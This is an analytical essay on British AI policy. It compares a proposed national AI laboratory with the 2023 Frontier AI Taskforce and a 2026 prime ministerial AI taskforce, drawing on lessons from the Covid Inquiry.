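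The case for ARIA's freedoms only partly applies to a national AI laboratory. When Labour wanted to give ARIA a mission, Phillips objected that the agency existed to find what nobody yet knew to ask for, and that the main public research funder could handle known missions. Sentinel would have had a mission from the start. It would still have needed ARIA's freedom to hire and buy quickly, but the argument for an empty business case is weaker when ministers already know what they want. ARIA's legal protection also lasts only ten years, after which a minister can close the agency with a signature, under a clause that Phillips and his colleagues added.

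### The Inquiry's verdict

Hallett published her findings on government decision-making in November 2025. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), she judged that the response of the UK's four governments was often "too little, too late". She found that lockdowns had saved lives but became inevitable only because of what the governments had done and failed to do. Dunton (2025) reported in *Covid Inquiry* that the delay in early 2020 may have caused more than 20,000 deaths. Starmer (2025), then prime minister, told Parliament that she had also found that the advice lacked proper economic and social modelling.

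She found that a toxic and chaotic culture in No 10 had made advice and decisions worse and senior leaders harder to recruit, and she mostly blamed Cummings and Johnson for it (Markson, 2025, *Covid Inquiry*). The BBC reported that Cummings, who had declined to respond to the findings before publication, accused the Inquiry of "coverups and rewriting history".

Phillips rejects the report too. He says Hallett chose witnesses by job title and largely missed the junior people who fixed things. To his knowledge, the Inquiry asked only one of the scientists who had worked inside No 10 for a statement. He thinks the report's errors all shift blame from institutions to familiar villains. He also endorses the technical objection that the estimate of deaths comes from models in which people carry on as normal until the government orders them to stay at home. If many had already been staying in, an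 earlier order would have saved fewer lives than estimated.

Like Johnson's former advisers, Ed Humpherson, head of the statistics regulator, raised the way the report had presented its modelling. He wrote to the Inquiry about it in February 2026, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports*. But Phillips's own paper of July 2020 also relied on a model of how people would behave, and it assumed that they would take a test every week.

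Phillips's claim that the Inquiry spared institutions goes too far. Hallett found that the health department had given misleading assurances about its readiness and, as Markson reported, criticised Sir Chris Wormald, its top official, for failing to correct them. She also recommended recruiting SAGE's experts openly, as Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025) notes, which would partly provide the wider range of advice that Phillips wanted. Her complaint about culture is compatible with his about hiring rules, and both could help explain why good people were hard to recruit. Phillips has the stronger case on witnesses, because an inquiry into how the government made decisions should have heard from more of the less senior people who were changing those decisions.

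### From testing to AI

Phillips and his co-authors applied the same diagnosis to AI in their June 2023 report for the Tony Blair Institute. They wrote that British institutions were "not configured" for science and technology, particularly when progress is exponential, and that the state needed to change how it draws on expertise and receives advice. Cummings told City Journal, an American magazine, that Westminster remained determined not to adapt despite the pandemic and a land war in Europe.

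In 2023, Tom Westgarth compared AI directly with Covid in *Time moves fast in AI years, and Britain is nowhere near ready*. He wrote that the growth in infections in January and February 2020 should have been enough to make governments act, and that AI was now growing in a similar way. Britain's Office for AI had only a couple of dozen staff and no regulatory powers. He wanted a larger body that would ask every department how new AI tools might help or harm its work.

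He was right about the speed, since AI has kept improving very quickly. But a government can learn more from an epidemic curve than from an AI curve. If infections double every three days, 100 cases become about 100,000 in a month, and by late February 2020 people could see from hospitals in China and Italy what each additional case might mean. A government can tell from the growth of AI that it has less time to prepare than it seems to have, but it gets much less idea of what to prepare for. Westgarth also pointed out that respected health bodies already existed in 2020 and still got basic things wrong, which is a reason to doubt that a bigger AI office would be enough.

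Better technical judgement would help with AI, though probably less than it would have helped with testing. Anyone who grasped the multiplication could see why the testing argument was strong, and the experts at the July meeting quickly agreed. AI researchers disagree about how soon superintelligence will come and how dangerous it will be, so a government that employed many of them would still have to choose whom to believe. In his July paper, Phillips wrote down his hypothesis and what critics would have to refute, then asked for a meeting of the people best able to refute it. Ministers could begin by doing the same with a warning about AI, without first setting up a new laboratory.

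## The AI taskforces of 2023 and 2026 compared with the proposal

In 2023 ministers set up the Frontier AI Taskforce. A technology investor led it, and it had recruits from leading laboratories and direct access to the prime minister. It was not the laboratory Phillips wanted, and it did not try to build a frontier model. It probably drew more on ideas already circulating in government than on Phillips's paper.

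### From building models to testing them

The government announced a taskforce on foundation models in March 2023, according to the AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), a briefing from the government's outside advisers on AI. Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. The taskforce got £100 million on 24 April, on top of about £900 million that the Budget had set aside for computing power.

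At that stage the government talked about building AI. Its press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, referred to "sovereign" national capabilities. The law firm Akin Gump wrote in *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* that Britain meant to develop models to rival ChatGPT, for use across the economy and especially in health care and education.

By June the emphasis had moved to safety. On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth, an investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018, as the taskforce's chair. His main job in the coming months would be safety research ahead of an international summit in November. The AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. The government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, promised that the taskforce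 would have the Vaccine Taskforce's agility and delegated authority.

On 7 September the unit became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said its mission was to build a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier of AI. In less than five months, the aim had changed from building and adopting British AI to testing other people's models. At the November summit the government turned the taskforce into a lasting body, the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

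### Why evaluation came first

Hogarth explained his priorities to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee five days after the name changed. In the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he described his core objective as "state capacity", by which he meant that government should have enough technical skill to judge the technology for itself. Researchers had left universities for companies, which were now assessing their own models. Hogarth thought OpenAI had made an earnest effort to test GPT-4 before its release, but he did not want the state to depend on companies' own assessments.

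When Hogarth arrived in June, the science department employed about 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to advise the minister. Rajkumar had three years of frontier experience. Eleven weeks later Hogarth had ten experts with about 50 years between them. Total years of experience is a crude measure, but the department did know far more than it had in the spring. Hogarth told the committee that private firms were offering such people ten times as much to stay.

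Baroness Harding, one of Hogarth's questioners, had run NHS Test and Trace in 2020 and told him she had been in a similar position. She asked how a team of AI researchers could design safeguards for society without, for example, an ethicist on its advisory board. Hogarth pointed to the board's security officials, including the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and to a practising family doctor. Harding also asked whether he was working only on risks and neglecting opportunities. He replied that cyberattacks and biological weapons were urgent and that the benefits could come later.

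That was a sensible order, but it carried the same risk as Harding's old job. Just as Test and Trace had little reason to question its choice of test, a unit that evaluates models has little reason to ask whether evaluation is enough. Phillips wrote a few weeks later that evaluating a model after a company has built it does nothing to slow the race. A government team answers half of his complaint by making the tests more independent, but it still tests models after they are built.

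The taskforce's small budget also pushed it towards testing. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a London company that released open models, told the committee that GPT-4 had cost something like $100 million to train. At 2023 exchange rates, the taskforce's whole £100 million would have paid for one such training run and left little for staff. Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor who had led work on the AI Council's briefing, said the money was to last five years. That is £20 million a year, about 0.3 per cent of the main public research funder's yearly spending and a fiftieth of Sentinel's suggested yearly budget.

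Britain could probably still have trained a smaller, respectable model in 2023. Brooks mentioned that Abu Dhabi's government had just funded an open model comparable to GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT. His firm stood to gain from public support for open models, but the example is fair. Hogarth's budget was too small to train a leading model, however, and he would have learned little about the dangers of leading models from a merely respectable one.

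### What the government adopted

The taskforce followed the vaccine model most closely in its choice of people, with the mixture of outside experts and experienced officials that had served Kate Bingham well. Like her, Hogarth came from venture capital and worked unpaid. He kept his existing job and sold valuable shares in AI companies to avoid conflicts of interest. Yarin Gal, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, became research director. The senior official, Ollie Ilott, came from Downing Street and had run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic.

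The Frontier AI Taskforce did not have ARIA's legal freedoms, which were non-negotiable in the Sentinel plan. It described itself as a start-up, but one that "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". It was part of the science department, whose top official answered for its spending, and the usual Treasury controls applied. Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The June promise of delegated authority seems to have meant political backing more than any change in the rules.

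The taskforce hired good people quickly and grew into an institution with a strong reputation, although by the standards of that plan a unit so small and so bound by the rules should have failed. The Centre for British Progress counts world-leading safety capability among Britain's serious assets in AI. *24 months*, a UK Sovereign AI essay calling for more national capability, cites the institute's assessments as evidence that frontier models already matter in cyber attack and defence.

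The plan's warning may still have been right about a laboratory that trained large models, since buying tens of thousands of chips under ordinary procurement rules would be much harder than hiring ten researchers. But it was too pessimistic about a testing body. The prime minister's desire for results before a summit seems to have made up for much of the missing legal freedom.

Cummings had seen in March that this might be possible. He wrote that Whitehall would not move fast on AI unless the prime minister made it a top personal priority and found new money. He thought the best partial remedy was to hire someone who reported to the prime minister, as Johnson had done with vaccines. He also thought No 10 had botched its chance and was unlikely to recover. By September No 10 had met both his conditions, at least on a small scale, though it did not buy the 100,000 chips he wanted.

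### Did the paper influence the taskforce?

The dates give little reason to think the paper prompted the taskforce. It was in circulation by 13 June 2023, when Blair and Hague cited it, but the government had announced the taskforce in March, and there is no sign that the paper had reached ministers by then. The comparison with the Vaccine Taskforce was also public by April, when insideHPC's *UK Announces £100M for AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023) carried the government's announcement that the new unit would follow its example.

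The AI Council has an earlier claim to have influenced the taskforce, since ministers could have taken most of the agenda from the council's papers. In December 2022 it sent ministers a memo urging them to act quickly to build national capability in large language models. Its April 2023 briefing warned that without such action Britain would face a technology gap that was increasingly hard to close. The briefing listed seven jobs for a national effort, starting with rigorous testing of what foundation models can and cannot do. The others included encouraging their use in areas of social need and securing access to the best models for national security. Lawrence told the Lords that he had also pressed, in an earlier road map, for AI projects with sponsors at the most senior levels of government.

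Shared wording is no better as evidence. Phillips complained in October 2023 that AI companies were "marking their own homework", but Hogarth had used the same phrase in his September report and again before the Lords. The phrase is common in Britain, so probably neither man needed to borrow it, but if either did, it was Phillips. "Sovereign capability" is also ordinary government language.

Matt Clifford advised the prime minister and the technology secretary on developing the taskforce while the government looked for a chair, according to the announcement that Business Connect reproduced. He later became vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board. Clifford also chaired ARIA, and Phillips told Statecraft in 2024 that Clifford and others there occasionally asked for his input. Phillips could easily have discussed AI with Clifford while Clifford was helping to shape the taskforce.

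Cummings was close to the same people. At the end of his March post, he recommended twelve social media accounts to readers who wanted to understand AI, including Hogarth's and that of Marc Warner, who worked on the AI Council's briefing. When Hogarth's researchers needed computing power, they turned to the data science team that Cummings had started for Johnson in 2020. Ideas can spread quickly in a circle this small, and outsiders cannot easily tell who had them first.

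Ministers also listened to people outside the circle. The New Statesman (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind briefed the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on existential risk in 2023. Hassabis also told ministers how language models could take over administrative work and make the state faster and more productive. A warning from the head of a leading laboratory would probably have influenced Sunak more than a paper by a former adviser to Johnson.

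It is plausible that Phillips influenced the taskforce, but nobody has shown it. An acknowledgement from someone who made the decisions would settle the matter. Neither the June announcement nor the September progress report mentions Phillips or his paper, though Hogarth does say that Rajkumar influenced many of the government's bold efforts on AI safety. When Phillips wrote about the taskforce in the Spectator that October, he claimed no part in it and attributed it to concern about the speed of progress.

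The case is slightly stronger for the June 2023 report by Blair and Hague, of which Phillips was a lead author. It recommended that the taskforce report directly to the prime minister, and five days later the government announced that Hogarth would report to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. However, IBTimes UK's *British government announces £100 million investment into new AI Taskforce* shows that the government was already planning an expert chair with a direct reporting line in April. Blair and Hague also wanted to dissolve the AI Council. By September Lawrence was speaking of it in the past tense, and he told the Lords he felt "a little annoyed" to hear that government had lacked expertise when he had been advising it for seven years. The report may have hastened the council's end, or ministers may have been planning it anyway.

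Britain would probably still have had a taskforce much like Hogarth's if Phillips had never written his paper. The government left out the part of his programme that was hardest to find elsewhere, a state laboratory on DeepMind's scale.

### The taskforce of 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and that month created the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance. The government again named the Vaccine Taskforce as the model. The new taskforce works mainly to spread the use of AI, including in public services, which Hogarth had put off until the risks were under control. The table uses Sentinel for the 2023 proposal because it is the most detailed version.

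| | Sentinel (proposed 2023) | Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) | Prime Minister's AI Taskforce (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Understand and control advanced AI | Evaluate the risks of frontier models | Spread the use of AI, including in public services |
| Leader | A technical expert, such as the head of a leading laboratory | Ian Hogarth, technology investor | Lord Vallance, former chief scientific adviser |
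| Reporting line | Independent, with ARIA's freedoms | Prime minister and technology secretary | Prime minister |
| Money | About £1 billion a year as a yardstick | £100 million at first | Unclear |
| Builds models? | Yes, though perhaps not at full scale | No, it tests companies' models | Not its main task |

Phillips has closer ties to Vallance, who leads this taskforce, than to Hogarth. Vallance attended the twice-weekly Cabinet Room meetings to design ARIA, sat on the panels that chose its leaders and later joined its board. Phillips called him incredibly helpful. But Vallance had proposed the Vaccine Taskforce, so he could have concluded that such a unit might work for AI without reading Phillips's paper.

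Vallance is a different kind of leader from Bingham or Hogarth because he has spent years in government, as chief scientific adviser and, from 2024, as science minister. He can probably obtain things from Whitehall that a newcomer could not. Phillips favoured outsiders partly because he thought insiders stop noticing what is wrong, but Vallance's record on vaccines suggests that this applies less to him.

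A more serious doubt is whether a taskforce suits the job. Lawrence, who had worked on machine learning in Amazon's supply chain, told the Lords in 2023 that organisations adopt new technology in two ways. Some set up a central group of specialists, which builds deep expertise quickly but struggles to pass it on. Others, like Amazon, put technical people in the teams that do the daily work, because outsiders who don't know the problem tend to design tools that don't work.

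A central group is much better suited to evaluating AI than to getting it adopted. A few dozen experts can examine a model on behalf of the whole country, but every hospital that wants to use AI for its waiting lists needs people who understand both the software and the lists. Bingham's team could secure the country's vaccines with a handful of contracts, and the health services already knew how to give injections. Vallance can also sign contracts centrally, but thousands of managers will decide whether anyone uses what he buys. His taskforce will probably do best if it removes obstacles such as slow procurement for these managers, and lets the people who will use the tools choose most of them.

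The Centre for British Progress would instead give the taskforce the single mission of building Britain's leverage to bargain for continued access to American models. Britain could bargain with its technical talent, some computing infrastructure and its diplomatic weight among middle powers, as well as its safety expertise. A remit for AI adoption, by contrast, could easily give the taskforce dozens of priorities.

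The argument for leverage is strong because adopting American models can weaken Britain's position. Once a tax office or a hospital runs on one, the country has more to lose if Washington cuts off access again. Chatham House describes how British governments have for two decades put the special relationship first in technology policy, expecting closeness to Washington to guarantee access to the best systems. DeepMind, Britain's most famous AI company, does not free the country from this dependence. The AI Now Institute calls the company a symbol both of British skill and of Britain's failure to compete at the frontier without American patronage.

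Burnham's government is also moving the AI Security Institute to the centre of government. The move should help the institute's warnings reach the prime minister, and its expertise is one of the few things Britain has that American laboratories want. But the move also brings the people who test AI closer to those whose job is to increase its use. Like the medicines regulator in the pandemic, the institute needs enough independence to publish findings that slow its colleagues down.

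Vallance can pursue both adoption and leverage. He could require any essential service that uses a foreign model to keep a substitute ready, perhaps an open model on machines in Britain, and to practise switching to it. The substitute could be noticeably worse, as long as the service kept running. He could then count how many services would keep running for a month without American models, which would give the taskforce a measurable goal like the one Bingham had and Hogarth lacked.
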